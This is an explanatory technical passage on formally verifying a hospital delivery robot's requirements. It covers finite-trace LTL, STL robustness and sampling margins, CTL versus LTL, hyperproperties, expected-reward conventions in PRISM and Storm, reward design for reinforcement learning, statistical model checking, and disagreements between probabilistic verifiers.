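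Some formulas are satisfiable on infinite runs but not on finite ones. Suppose the robot must visit Ward A at least once, must visit Ward B at some point after each visit to A and A at some point after each visit to B, and can't be in both at once. On an infinite run it can alternate forever. No finite run satisfies all of this, because the last visit to either ward would require a later visit to the other. This example is adapted from De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali (2014). *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces* uses the original against a shortcut in the planning literature. The shortcut takes the automaton for infinite runs and accepts any finite run that ends in one of its accepting states. For this formula, the infinite-run automaton has accepting states, but the correct finite-run automaton accepts nothing.

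### Which formulas survive

De Giacomo and colleagues then ask when the confusion does no harm. They extend a finite run to an infinite one by adding a label "end", which stays true forever while every other label stays false. A formula is "insensitive to infiniteness" if, for every finite run, it is true of the run exactly when it is true of the extended run. Applied to some requirements for the robot, the definition gives:

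| Formula | True of a finite run if | True of the extended run if | Insensitive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| G(alarm → F dock) | the robot docks after every alarm before the log ends | the same | yes |
| GF charged | the robot is charged at the last step | never | no |
| G far | the robot is far from people at every step | never | no |
| G ¬near | the robot is never near anyone | the same | yes |

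The last two rows express the same requirement if "near" is the opposite of "far". Only one passes, because the extension makes both labels false. A party can therefore sometimes avoid such a failure by naming the bad event instead of the good state.

An ordinary LTL tool can check whether a formula is insensitive. De Giacomo and colleagues translate the formula by writing "end" explicitly into each operator, so that F p becomes "at some step, p and not end", and G p becomes "at every step, p or end". The original formula is insensitive if and only if it is equivalent to its translation on all the extended runs. They ran this check on the 18 standard patterns of DECLARE, a language that describes business processes by rules. All passed except the pattern that forbids one task directly after another, which fails for the same reason as the rule about two deliveries in a row. *First-order Temporal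 Logic on Finite Traces* (2022) extends the idea to formulas about "every" or "some" individual.

The extension with "end" is only one assumption about what follows the log. It suits labels for actions, which stop when the process stops. For labels that describe a state, De Giacomo and colleagues point to earlier work that instead repeats the last state forever. Under that assumption GF charged keeps its truth value, since a robot that is charged at the last step stays charged. Whether the formula keeps its truth value therefore depends on whether the robot actually stays on its dock.

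A safer method is to state how the finite property applies to an infinite run. *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024) does this by requiring the property to hold for every finite beginning of the run, for some beginning, for infinitely many, or for all but finitely many. GF charged then means "infinitely many beginnings end with the robot charged", and FG charged means "all but finitely many do", so the two formulas again have different meanings. *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (2026) translates LTL into this language.

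### What happens between two samples

The safety engineer's requirement, G[0,3600](d ≥ 0.5), covers a fixed period, so the end of the log is not a problem. As before, though, someone can come too close between two samples. A bound on how fast the distance changes limits how far d can fall below 0.5 unrecorded.

Let L be the highest speed at which the distance can change, let Δ be the time between samples, and suppose that two consecutive samples both show at least m metres. At a moment s seconds after the first sample, the distance has had s seconds to fall, so it is at least m − Ls. It also has only Δ − s seconds left to return to m, so it is at least m − L(Δ − s). Both bounds apply, so the worst moment is halfway between the samples, where they are equal:

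> d ≥ m − LΔ/2

With L = 2 metres per second and Δ = 0.1 seconds, an unseen dip is at most 0.1 metres. If every sample from the start to the end of the hour is at least 0.6 metres, the robot has kept its half-metre distance throughout. The bound can't be improved without further information, since a person could step in at full speed and straight back out between samples. *Robust Decidability of Sampled-Data Control of Nonlinear Systems with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) uses a margin of the same form, half the sampling period times a bound on speed.

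L has to cover the robot's speed as well as the person's. If people walk at up to 2 metres per second and the robot drives towards them at 1, then L is 3 and the sampled distances must be at least 0.65 metres, plus any sensor error. Slower sampling also increases the required distance. With one sample per second and L = 2, it would be 1.5 metres, which is hard to maintain in a hospital corridor.

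### Robustness values

This derivation works for a plain "always". For other timed formulas, engineers use a robustness value, which is a number that measures how far a signal is from changing the formula's truth value. The usual rules for computing it are:

| Formula | Robustness value |
| --- | --- |
| d ≥ 0.5 | d − 0.5 |
| not φ | minus the value of φ |
| φ and ψ | the smaller of the two values |
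| φ or ψ | the larger of the two values |
| G[a,b] φ | the lowest value of φ during the interval |
| F[a,b] φ | the highest value of φ during the interval |

If the robot's closest approach to anyone during the hour is 0.62 metres, the value of the engineer's requirement is 0.12. Any other signal that always stays less than 0.12 metres from this one also satisfies the requirement. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, prove this for metric temporal logic, a close relative of STL. *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (2026) proves that a small change in the signal, such as noise, changes the value by at most a fixed multiple of that change, because taking minima and maxima never amplifies a difference.

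A positive value means that the signal satisfies the formula, and a negative value means that it doesn't. If the value is 0, the formula may be true or false. For example, if the minimum of the distance d is exactly 0.5 metres, then "always d ≥ 0.5" is true and "always d > 0.5" is false, but both have the value 0. Even a formula that can't be false can have the value 0, as "d ≥ 2 or d ≤ 2" does when d is exactly 2.

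The size of the value needs more careful interpretation than its sign. It can understate how much change the signal would tolerate. In one of Fainekos and Pappas's examples, the value is 1, although the signal could move by 2 without violating the formula. For true formulas built only from basic statements with "and" and "always", such as the engineer's, the value is exact. The value also doesn't measure tolerance to changes in timing. Suppose a door sensor must show at least 3 volts at some moment in the first minute, and it jumps from 0 to 5 volts after 59.9 seconds. The value is 2, but a delay of 0.2 seconds would have violated the requirement.

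Combining the parties' requirements into one value creates another problem, because the value depends on the units. If the robot has 0.12 metres to spare on distance and 8 percentage points to spare on battery charge, the value of "both" is the smaller number, 0.12, which comes from the distance. If the engineer switches to centimetres, the distance has 12 to spare, so the value becomes 8, which comes from the battery. The sign doesn't change with the units, but if a hospital ranked policies by this value, the ranking would depend partly on the choice of units.

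### From samples to timed formulas

Fainekos and Pappas use robustness to show from samples that a continuous signal satisfies a formula. They first make the formula stricter by extending every "always" interval by Δ at each end and shortening every "eventually" interval by Δ at each end. For samples 0.1 seconds apart, "eventually, within 5 to 60 seconds" becomes "eventually, within 5.1 to 59.9 seconds". If the robustness of the stricter formula on the samples is greater than LΔ, the continuous signal satisfies the original formula.

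For the engineer's requirement, this general theorem needs a margin of 0.2 metres, twice the margin derived above, because it uses each sample to cover moments up to a full step away. However, it also applies to nested formulas with "until" and "eventually". In one of the paper's examples, the signal sin t + sin 2t, sampled every 0.2 seconds, must drop to −1 or below between π and 2π seconds after any moment when it is at least 1.5. The signal changes by at most 3 per second, so the margin is 0.6. The robustness on the samples is about 0.74, which exceeds the margin, so the continuous signal passes.

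This works only if there are enough samples. "Always between seconds 1 and 2" is trivially true of a list that has no sample in that second. Fainekos and Pappas avoid such cases by requiring every interval in the formula to be more than three times as long as the sampling step. That excludes requirements about an exact moment. A second theorem allows them if the sampling rate is constant and the intervals begin and end on samples. It places the continuous robustness within LΔ of the sampled robustness, so it can also establish a violation. If the sampled robustness lies between −LΔ and LΔ, the theorem establishes neither satisfaction nor violation, and the engineer has to sample more often.

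All of this needs a useful bound L, which an alarm doesn't have because it switches from off to on instantly. Furia and Rossi (2009), in *A Theory of Sampling for Continuous-time Metric Temporal Logic*, study signals made of such on/off labels. Instead of bounding how fast a signal changes, they assume that no label changes again within one sampling period, so none can switch on and off between samples. Their results cover formulas in which no temporal operator contains another, but they evaluate these formulas at every moment, which is enough for rules like "every alarm leads to docking in time".

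Even then, the timing becomes less precise. A label that is true at one sample may turn false just afterwards, so the samples leave up to one sampling period of uncertainty on each side. Suppose the robot must reach its dock between 10 and 60 seconds after an alarm, to give people time to get out of its way, and a tool has verified this using samples one second apart. In continuous time, the result guarantees only that the robot docks between 9 and 61 seconds after the alarm. For a requirement that something "always" hold during the interval, the guaranteed interval shrinks from 10–60 seconds to 11–59.

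Furia and Rossi's translation also depends on how the formula is written. "If p holds, then p holds at some moment exactly one second later" and "if p holds, then p holds at every moment exactly one second later" are equivalent in continuous time, since only one such moment exists. To guarantee the first, their translation requires that p hold in no sample, whereas for the second it only requires p to hold in the samples around one second later. Their verification method can therefore fail to decide a true requirement at every sampling rate. The remedy is to rewrite the formulas, so a party that gets "don't know" from such a tool has reason to try that before buying a faster sensor.

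### When whole seconds are enough

Sometimes no margin is needed. In *What good are digital clocks?*, Henzinger, Manna and Pnueli (1992) studied systems whose behaviour is a sequence of events with exact times, and asked when a tool can treat every event as if it happened at a whole second.

Misra (2018), in *A Note on Digitization of Real-Time Models and Logics*, sets out the argument. Choose a cutoff between 0 and 1. Round a time down if its fractional part is at most the cutoff, and round it up otherwise. Different cutoffs can give different rounded versions of the same behaviour. The method needs two conditions:

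- If a behaviour is possible in the system, so are all its rounded versions.
- If all the rounded versions of a behaviour satisfy the requirement, so does the behaviour itself.

Suppose a tool has verified the requirement for all behaviours with whole-second times. By the first condition, the rounded versions of any real behaviour of the system are also behaviours of the system, so they satisfy the requirement. By the second condition, the real behaviour satisfies it too.

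For example, a robot may be required to dock at most 60 seconds after an alarm. If the alarm sounds at 0.3 seconds and the robot docks at 60.4, it is 0.1 seconds late. With a cutoff of 0.3, the alarm time is rounded down to 0 and the docking time up to 61, so the tool finds the violation. Henzinger and colleagues prove that the second condition holds for time-bounded responses like this one and for time-bounded "always" requirements. It also holds for any requirement that depends only on the order of events.

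The first condition can fail if the system's model contains a strict limit. Suppose the model says that the robot always leaves its dock less than 60 seconds after a call. The robot may leave after 59.5 seconds, which can round to 60, and the model doesn't allow 60. The usual fix is to change "less than" to "at most" in the model. This makes the model an over-approximation, which is safe for requirements that must hold on all runs.

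Integer clocks would suit the ward staff's docking requirement if the staff added a deadline to it. The method doesn't help with the engineer's half-metre limit, because it rounds the times of events already in the model, and a sensor that reads the distance ten times a second can miss a crossing of that limit altogether.

### What could still happen

Sampling and rounding both deal with one behaviour at a time. Misra notes that such methods don't directly capture branching, the choice among several possible futures. Suppose the ward staff require that a restart always remain possible. The robot may never need one, but it must never enter a state from which nobody can restart it.

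Computation tree logic (CTL), the logic that PCTL extends with probabilities, can express this. It puts one of two symbols directly in front of each temporal operator. A means "on all runs from here", and E means "on some run from here". The requirement is then:

> AG EF restart

At every state that the robot can reach, some run leads to a restart.

No LTL formula is equivalent to AG EF restart. Deleting runs from a model can make AG EF restart false, as well as the requirement that the robot can still get back to its dock, but it never makes a true LTL formula false. For example, AG EF restart is true of a model in which the robot can either keep working forever or restart at any time and go back to work. Removing the restart leaves only the run in which the robot works forever, so AG EF restart becomes false.

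An engineer who has only an LTL tool might write GF restart instead. That formula requires the robot to actually restart again and again, which the ward staff don't want.

There are also LTL formulas with no equivalent in CTL. One is FG stable, where "stable" means that a step has no reset. It can express the requirement that a robot may reset itself a few times after a software update but must eventually stop. The obvious CTL candidate is AF AG stable, which requires every run to reach a state after which no reset is possible. The two formulas differ for a robot that can reset at most once more, at any time. Each of its runs is eventually always stable, so FG stable is true. But on the run where the robot never resets, a reset stays possible forever, so AF AG stable is false.

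A comparison of two robots rules out every other CTL formula as well. The first has a budget of n resets and can work normally for any length of time before each one, so FG stable is true of it. The second starts with an unlimited budget, and after each reset it either keeps that budget or drops to n. It can keep resetting forever, so FG stable is false of it. But every CTL formula with temporal operators nested at most n deep has the same truth value for both robots.

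The proof is by induction on the depth of nesting. With no temporal operators, a formula depends only on the current label, which is the same for both robots. Now suppose that formulas nested k deep can't distinguish any two budgets of at least k, including the unlimited one. One more operator doesn't help. All of CTL can be written with just three:

- EX ("at some next state"): both robots have next states with the same labels and with budgets of at least k, and the inner formula can't distinguish these.
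- EG ("on some run, always"): a robot that is working normally can just continue, so the answer depends only on whether the inner formula is true now.
- E with "until": a robot with a bigger budget can first use up its extra resets and then follow the other robot's route. The inner formulas can't distinguish the states on this detour from the states where the other robot starts its route. In the opposite direction, the robot with the smaller budget can skip the detour.

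Every CTL formula has finite depth, so for each formula there is an n at which it gives the wrong result for one of the two robots.

The ward staff's original requirements avoid the problem, since G(alarm → F dock) is equivalent to AG(alarm → AF dock), and GF charged is equivalent to AG AF charged. For a mixture of requirements, the parties can use CTL*, which allows A and E before any combination of temporal operators. It includes both A FG stable and AG EF restart, as well as single formulas that combine them. A verifier can check nested formulas from the inside out, as it does for PCTL with a fixed policy. CTL* removes the conflict between LTL and CTL, but it can't express the other three parties' requirements because it doesn't add distances, durations or probabilities.

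### Did the formula mean what the party meant?

Like a theorem about the wrong definition, a perfect translation is little help if the ward staff's first formula doesn't express what they want.

*Little Tricky Logic* (2022) tested people on LTL with three types of question. Participants did badly at turning English into LTL and revealed many misconceptions, in contrast to the other two types. Anyone who writes requirements in LTL has to do this translation. Even correct answers can hide a misunderstanding. For example, "x until y, and eventually y" can be a correct answer, but the second half is redundant, which suggests that the writer thinks "until" doesn't guarantee y. Some participants might have made fewer errors with the tool they normally used, which checks what formulas mean, but the instructions told them to check only the syntax.

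Reading formulas is hard too. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people, some of them familiar with formal methods, whether sets of STL constraints would keep an agent out of harm and let it complete its task in a grid-based game of capture the flag. They were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. If the questions were yes-or-no, random guessing would average 50%. Familiarity with formal methods and level of education both significantly affected accuracy.

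Participants also tended to approve the specifications they saw, so they were more accurate on valid ones and less accurate on invalid ones. This bias is worse for a hospital than the opposite one, because ward staff are asked to sign off formulas in order to catch the wrong ones. The result may not fully carry over to a hospital, since the study used a grid game and people who had worked with one requirement for weeks would probably do better. But it is a good reason not to treat a signature under a formula as strong evidence that the formula is right.

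AI systems can now write the formulas, but *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) warns that language models make errors when they translate requirements into STL, so people must supervise them carefully. Models have improved a lot since then, but supervising them still means reading formulas, which Siu and colleagues found people are bad at. A tool can check automatically whether a set of STL requirements contradicts itself, but a consistent set can still differ from what people intended.

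Showing people runs instead of formulas would probably help. A good test case is the one pattern that failed the check in De Giacomo and colleagues' paper. According to their table of DECLARE patterns, it means that tasks a and b can't come next to each other. But the printed formula, G(a ↔ X ¬b), uses "if and only if" where the description needs only "if a, then", so it also requires b to come directly after every step at which a doesn't happen. Their automatic check couldn't have caught this, since it compared each formula with a translation of the same formula, not with the description. The formula needlessly forbids a run with two cleaning tasks in a row, neither of them a or b, and seeing that run would make the mistake obvious even to someone who has never heard of temporal logic.

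## Probabilities and rewards that mean different things

Showing people individual runs can help with the ward staff's formulas, but not with the insurer's or the operator's, because those concern all the runs together, weighted by their probabilities. Rajhans and Krogh's conjunction rule excludes the insurer's and operator's formulas for the same reason.

### Requirements on all runs at once

Clarkson and Schneider worked out this difference for computer security in *Hyperproperties* (2009). They define a trace property as a set of runs, such as the runs that satisfy an LTL formula, and a hyperproperty as a set of sets of runs. A hyperproperty therefore specifies which whole systems are acceptable.

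One of their examples is response time. "The mean response time in each run is less than 1 second" is a trace property, because one can check each run by itself. "The mean response time over all runs is less than 1 second" is not, because whether a slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others are. A system with rare, very slow runs can violate the first requirement and satisfy the second. A hospital could similarly demand that, on every working day, deliveries use an average of at most 9.5 Wh, or that the expected energy of a delivery be at most 9.5 Wh. The operator's formula expresses only the second demand.

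Deleting runs from a model never breaks a trace property, but it can break a hyperproperty. In an example from Clarkson and Schneider, a program may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, so the set of possible outputs is the same whatever the secret is. A second program always outputs the secret bit. Every run of the second program is also a possible run of the first, but only the second reveals the secret.

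The same thing happens with averages. Suppose half the deliveries in the operator's model take 4 Wh and half take 14 Wh, for an average of 9 Wh. If the real robot never makes the 4 Wh deliveries, its average is 14 Wh. A model with extra runs therefore doesn't protect the operator the way it protects the safety engineer.

A model with extra probability distributions does protect the operator. If nobody knows exactly how often a trolley blocks the corridor, the model can allow any value from 10% to 30%, and the verifier can compute the worst case. In the four-state model, the corridor route takes 8 Wh on average when the probability is 20%, and at most 8.7 Wh on average when it can lie anywhere in that range. Allowing more distributions cannot improve the worst case, so a bound that holds for the larger set also holds for the smaller one.

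Two probability bounds can be combined if they concern the same Markov chain. If the robot collides with probability at most 0.001 and docks late with probability at most 0.002, the probability of at least one of these is at most the sum, 0.003. The robot therefore avoids both with probability at least 0.997, whether or not the two events are independent. If the bounds come from different chains, adding them is not justified until someone shows that both chains describe the same robot.

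We can include a verdict without probabilities in such a sum by using the probability that its assumptions fail. The engineer proved that the robot keeps its distance if the sensor never fails and nobody moves faster than 2 metres per second. According to the insurer's row in the ledger, about one sensor reading in a million is wrong. With one reading per second, the chance of a wrong reading during the hour is at most 0.0036. So if the assumption about speed is right, the robot keeps its distance with probability at least 0.9964. This is weaker than the certainty the engineer wanted, but it no longer conflicts with what the insurer claims.

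### Sure and almost sure

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin forever. The probability of getting only tails in the first n tosses is 1/2ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows, so the coin eventually comes up heads with probability 1. But tails forever is still a possible run. An LTL verifier therefore reports that F heads is false and returns that run as a counterexample, while a probabilistic verifier reports that P≥1[F heads] is true. Both results are correct because F heads holds almost surely but not surely. PRISM has operators for both properties, so a user can check both on the same model and get different answers.

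For some systems, almost-sure success is the best achievable result. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (Hensel, Junges and colleagues, 2020) describes Herman's protocol, in which identical processes form a ring and some hold tokens. The aim is to leave exactly one token. No deterministic algorithm can do this, because identical processes need randomness to behave differently. Herman's protocol is randomised and succeeds with probability 1.

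The difference between "on every run" and "with probability 1" matters only for requirements that can't fail at a definite moment. If a run violates "never within half a metre", it does so after finitely many steps. In a Markov chain, each of those steps has a positive probability, so the violation does too. For this kind of requirement, the two readings are therefore equivalent. They are not equivalent for G(alarm → F dock) and GF charged, so the ward staff are the only party in the hospital who have to choose between them. A requirement that holds on every run of a model also holds with probability 1 on that model, but the converse is not true in general.

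In a finite Markov chain, whether an LTL formula holds with probability 1 depends only on which transitions are possible, not on their exact probabilities. F heads holds almost surely even if the coin comes up heads with probability one in a million. Almost-sure results are therefore insensitive to small errors in the probabilities, but they depend on the probabilities staying fixed. Suppose more trolleys keep arriving in a blocked corridor, so that it clears with probability 1/2 on the robot's first attempt, 1/4 on the second, 1/8 on the third, and so on. The probability that it never clears is then (1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/8)…, which is about 0.29.

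The usual way to reconcile the two kinds of tool is to give the LTL verifier a fairness assumption. For the coin, it is:

> GF toss → GF heads

This assumption excludes any run with infinitely many tosses but only finitely many heads. Every remaining run with infinitely many tosses contains a head, so the LTL verifier now also returns "yes". For the robot, the corresponding assumption would be that if it keeps trying the corridor, it keeps getting through. The ward staff's assumption that a blocked corridor always clears serves the same purpose.

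A fairness assumption can be too weak to prove a property that holds with probability 1. A fair coin eventually comes up heads twice in a row with probability 1, but the assumption above also allows a coin that alternates between heads and tails forever. Proving the property with an LTL tool requires a stronger assumption, for example that if the coin is tossed infinitely often right after coming up heads, infinitely many of those tosses also come up heads.

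The assumption is justified when the excluded runs have probability 0, as they do for repeated coin tosses or for trolleys that come and go at random. It isn't justified for two robots that each wait for the other to move, because no random event ever ends the wait.

### When the robot never arrives

Expected costs have a similar problem with runs that never reach their goal, but these runs can have substantial probability. Suppose the robot delivers its medicine with probability 0.9, using 10 Wh. With probability 0.1, it gets stuck after using 4 Wh, switches off and never delivers. The operator wants the expected energy until delivery to be at most 9.5 Wh, so someone has to decide how to count runs without a delivery.

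There are at least four options, and each has a use. Kwiatkowska, Parker and Wiltsche (2017), in *PRISM-games*, explain three that their verifier offers:

- A missed goal counts as infinite. This suits the expected time to complete a task, because a task that never finishes takes forever.
- A missed goal counts as whatever the run used in total. This suits resources such as energy, which the robot uses whether or not it succeeds.
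- A missed goal counts as zero. This suits a reward that a designer wants to maximise, because a run can't earn anything by never finishing.

The fourth option is to average over only the successful runs, which gives a conditional expectation. *Maximizing the Conditional Expected Reward for Reaching the Goal* (Baier, Klein and colleagues, 2017) mentions uses such as calculating the expected energy consumption given that a list of jobs finishes within an hour, or the expected cost of repairs given that a particular failure occurs.

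| What a missed delivery counts as | Expected energy | At most 9.5 Wh? | Where it is available |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| infinite | infinite | no | PRISM's F, PRISM-games' F∞ |
| energy used | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4 Wh | yes | PRISM's C, PRISM-games' Fc |
| zero | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9.0 Wh | yes | PRISM-games' F0 |
| left out | 10 Wh | no | Storm's conditional queries |

The operator's formula, R≤9.5[F delivered], therefore fails in PRISM. PRISM's FAQ describes the infinite value as a design choice and explains that a run that never reaches its goal usually keeps accumulating reward, for example when the reward measures time. The stuck robot is an exception because it switches itself off.

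PRISM's total reward, C, counts all the energy a run ever uses. Here it gives 9.4 Wh, provided that the model also stops counting energy after a delivery. But if the modeller gives the stuck robot any standby consumption, however small, that consumption adds up forever and the total becomes infinite. F avoids this problem after a delivery because it stops counting there. So the choice between F and C can reverse the verdict, and so can a small standby consumption in the model.

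The *Properties* page of Storm's documentation describes F as the expected reward until the system reaches the goal, but gives no rule for runs that never reach it. An operator can find out which rule Storm applies by running it on a three-state model of this example, for which all the possible answers are known. Using a proof assistant doesn't settle the matter either, since of the two Isabelle developments that disagreed about a stuck robot, one had chosen the infinite value and the other zero.

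Under PRISM's convention, the maximum expected reward in a model without a fixed policy is finite only if every policy reaches the goal with probability 1. If the robot can wait at its dock forever, one policy is never to set off, so PRISM evaluates R≤9.5[F delivered] as false however efficient the deliveries are. The minimum expected reward is finite as long as some policy reaches the goal with probability 1.

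Counting a missed delivery as zero, or as the energy used, creates an incentive to fail when the aim is to minimise a quantity such as energy. If the robot in the example got stuck half the time instead of a tenth of the time, its expected energy would fall to 5 Wh with failures counted as zero, or to 7 Wh with failures counted as the energy used. A search for the policy with the lowest expected energy would therefore favour getting stuck.

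The conditional expectation leaves out failed trips, which hides failure without directly rewarding it. A robot that uses 9 Wh to deliver on one trip in a hundred and gets stuck on all the others has a conditional expectation of 9 Wh, so it passes.

Conditional expectations are also harder to optimise. In an example adapted from Baier and colleagues, half of all trips go by lift, which costs r Wh and always succeeds. On the other half, the robot is in a corridor where it can deliver at no cost, or first make a detour that costs 1 Wh and strands it half the time. After each detour it survives, it has the same choice again. If it plans n detours before delivering, the expected energy of successful trips is:

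> r + (n − r) / (2ⁿ + 1)

The worst case is two detours if the lift uses no energy, but three if it uses 1 Wh. So the worst behaviour in the corridor depends on the energy use of a lift that the robot can no longer take. With an ordinary expected total, the worst choice in a state depends only on what can still happen. Baier and colleagues give an exponential-time algorithm for the general case.

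The operator would do better with two requirements, because a single number can't show both how likely the robot is to deliver and how much energy it uses. One would set a minimum probability of delivery, say 0.99, and the other would limit the expected energy used, whether or not the robot delivers. The robot in the example meets the energy limit with 9.4 Wh but clearly fails the delivery requirement.

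### Turning temporal logic into rewards

A reward can represent a collision probability as well as energy, which is one reason to try expressing all four parties' requirements as rewards. Another is that developers who train the policy by reinforcement learning already need a reward, because the learning algorithm tries out actions and adjusts the policy to collect more reward.

*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) studies what a translation from temporal logic to rewards can preserve. The typical method builds the same product of automaton and model that is used to verify an MDP. It then attaches rewards to the product's transitions, so that collecting reward roughly corresponds to satisfying the formula, and runs a standard learning algorithm. The algorithm can sample transitions but, unlike a verifier, isn't given their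 probabilities.

Many learning algorithms maximise a discounted sum, in which the reward at step i, counting from 0, is multiplied by γⁱ for some γ below 1. Discounting changes the operator's requirement. With γ = 0.9, a robot that uses 1 Wh on each of 12 steps has a discounted total of about 7.2 Wh, so the robot would meet a limit of 9.5 Wh even though every delivery takes 12 Wh. PRISM also accepts discount factors, so this mistake is possible in a verifier too.

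Discounting can also select the wrong policy for a temporal requirement. Suppose that the requirement is F delivered and the robot gets a reward of 1 when it delivers. It can take a shortcut, which delivers at once with probability 0.8 and otherwise strands it forever. Or it can wait at a door that opens with probability q at each step, and deliver as soon as it opens. Waiting satisfies F delivered with probability 1, so it is the better policy. But its discounted value is only:

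> q / (1 − γ(1 − q))

With γ = 0.99, waiting is worth about 0.92 if q is 0.1, but only 0.50 if q is 0.01. The shortcut is worth 0.8 in both cases, so the learner correctly waits when q is 0.1 but wrongly takes the shortcut when q is 0.01. Raising γ to 0.999 fixes the second case, but the learner will still choose wrongly if q is small enough. Because the learner doesn't know q in advance, no value of γ is guaranteed to work.

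More complex rewards don't always remove the problem. Alur and colleagues consider reward machines, which use a finite automaton to make the reward depend on what happened earlier. They show that for some LTL formulas, every reward machine with discounting fails under some transition probabilities, because a policy can then maximise the reward without maximising the probability of satisfying the formula.

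For discounted rewards, some learning algorithms have a limit, known in advance, on how often they output a policy that is far from optimal. The limit holds with high probability and depends on the size of the model and the desired accuracy, but not on the transition probabilities. Alur and colleagues prove that no learning algorithm has such a guarantee for "never reach a bad state" or "eventually reach a good state".

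The robot example shows why the guarantee can be impossible. Suppose the robot must never fall down the stairs, and one of its routes passes them again and again. If the chance of slipping on each pass is exactly zero, the robot stays safe forever with probability 1. If the chance is one in a million, it eventually falls with probability 1. An arbitrarily small change in the model can therefore change the probability of staying safe from 1 to 0, and no number of trials fixed in advance can rule out such a change. Yang, Littman and Carbin showed at about the same time that the guarantee is impossible for every LTL requirement that no fixed number of steps can decide.

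This negative result does not apply to the insurer's requirement, which ends after 1,000 steps. A one-in-a-million chance of an accident per step changes the probability of an accident in that period by at most 0.001. The ward staff's two formulas have no step limit, so the result applies to them.

One response is to assume some knowledge of the probabilities. If the developers know that the door opens with probability at least 0.01 at each step, γ = 0.999 is high enough to make waiting the better choice. Another is to replace the discounted sum with the long-run average reward per step, which does not discount later rewards.

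Maximizing the average reward per step also fails. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for every step on which it is charged. One policy reaches a permanent charger with probability 0.5 and otherwise never recharges. Another recharges with certainty on one step in ten, forever. Their average rewards are 0.5 and 0.1, so the learner chooses the first, even though it satisfies GF charged with probability only 0.5 and the second satisfies it with probability 1.

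To correct this, the reward must not depend on how often the robot recharges. If the developers know which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are, they can still find the end components of the product in which the robot can satisfy the formula. For each one, they choose a fixed rule that keeps the robot inside and makes it visit every state there again and again. They give a reward of 1 for each step on which the robot follows the rule and 0 for every other step. A robot that follows such a rule forever earns an average reward of 1 per step, however rarely it recharges. The highest average reward therefore equals the highest probability of satisfying the formula. This works for all omega-regular requirements, meaning those that an automaton on infinite runs can express, which include all of LTL.

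The construction requires knowing which transitions are possible. In the staircase example, if the developers believe a slip is impossible but it happens even once in a million steps, the correct reward for the model without the slip is wrong for the model with it.

Adding up the parties' rewards causes another problem, because a gain for one party can offset a loss to another. Suppose each delivery adds 1 to the total and each collision subtracts 100. A faster robot that makes ten deliveries an hour, with 0.02 expected collisions, scores 8. A slower one that makes six, with 0.0005 expected collisions, scores 5.95. The learner would select the faster robot, although the insurer would reject it. Multi-objective checking avoids this by keeping a separate limit for each party.

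The developers can still use rewards to find a policy, but the hospital should keep the original formulas and verify the finished policy against them. Alur and colleagues list this kind of independent check as one of the advantages of logical requirements.

### Results at 95% confidence

Some verdicts about probabilities come from sampling. Andriushchenko and colleagues explain that a probabilistic model checker computes its answer from a complete representation of the model in memory, while a statistical model checker simulates random runs and analyses the results. Sampling can handle models far too large to store, but it needs a probability for every choice, so someone must first fix the policy and decide how likely each movement of the visitors is.

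Suppose a tool checks the insurer's requirement by simulating 2,995 independent runs of 1,000 steps, and none of them contains a collision. If the true collision probability were above 0.001, the chance of no collision in any run would be below 0.999^2995, or just under 5%. The tool can therefore report, with 95% confidence, that the probability is at most 0.001.

The 0.001 is a limit on how often the robot collides. The 95% means that if the robot exceeded this limit, the test would wrongly pass it at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that the robot is safe with probability 95%, which would also depend on how likely it was to be safe before the test.

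A proof assistant has no way to represent such a result. Its rules derive true conclusions from true premises, so if someone enters "the collision probability is at most 0.001" as a premise, every theorem that uses it is proved as if the premise were certain, and the 5% is no longer recorded. If the premise is false, it may also contradict a correct theorem about the same model.

A proof assistant can verify the statement about the method, that a robot with a collision probability above 0.001 passes the test with probability at most 5%. The simulated runs provide evidence but not a proof. The hospital's ledger should therefore record the error probability alongside each sampled result and carry it over to any claim that depends on that result.

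If several such results have error probabilities α₁ to αₖ, the chance that at least one of the tests goes wrong is at most α₁ + … + αₖ. Four results at 95% confidence therefore give only 80% confidence in all four.

Reporting only the tests that passed weakens the evidence further. Suppose the company tests 14 versions of the policy, each slightly too dangerous, with fresh simulations for each. Each version has almost a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is about 51%. If the company then shows the hospital only the version that passed, it can truthfully report "95% confidence", so the hospital has to ask how many versions failed.

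Sampling also suits some requirements better than others. It works for collisions within 1,000 steps but not for GF charged, since every simulation is finite. According to Clarkson and Schneider, no finite set of observations can refute a limit on the mean over all runs, since enough low-energy runs could still bring the mean down. Drawing a conclusion about the operator's 9.5 Wh limit from a sample therefore requires an additional assumption, such as a maximum that a single delivery can use. The battery's capacity would provide that maximum if the robot can't recharge on the way.

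## How often verifiers disagree or err

The examples so far assume that each tool answers correctly about its own model. Competitions between verifiers give some idea of how often this assumption fails, and sometimes why.

*Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* lists four sources of error in probabilistic verifiers: programming mistakes, algorithms that their designers wrongly believed to be sound, rounding in computer arithmetic, and faults in outside software such as commercial solvers. Users can also introduce errors by configuring a tool wrongly, for example by mistyping a formula, or by comparing tools that give the same formula different meanings.

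### Contradictory answers on 12 of 46 queries

For the 2023 comparison of probabilistic verifiers, Andriushchenko and colleagues tested EPMC, PRISM and Storm on 46 multi-objective queries about probabilities and total rewards, using models from eight families. The one-model view depends on queries of this type. To make the queries hard, the team set each limit at roughly 90% of the best value a policy could achieve for that objective alone.

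The tools contradicted each other on 12 of the 46 queries. Andriushchenko and colleagues found it hard to tell which answers were right, and they give no cause for the contradictions. All three tools use the same method by default, so one might have expected them to agree. Rounding alone probably doesn't explain all 12 cases, because a tiny numerical error changes a yes-or-no answer only if the limits lie very close to the Pareto curve. Other possible causes are estimates that stopped too early, programming mistakes and small differences in semantics.

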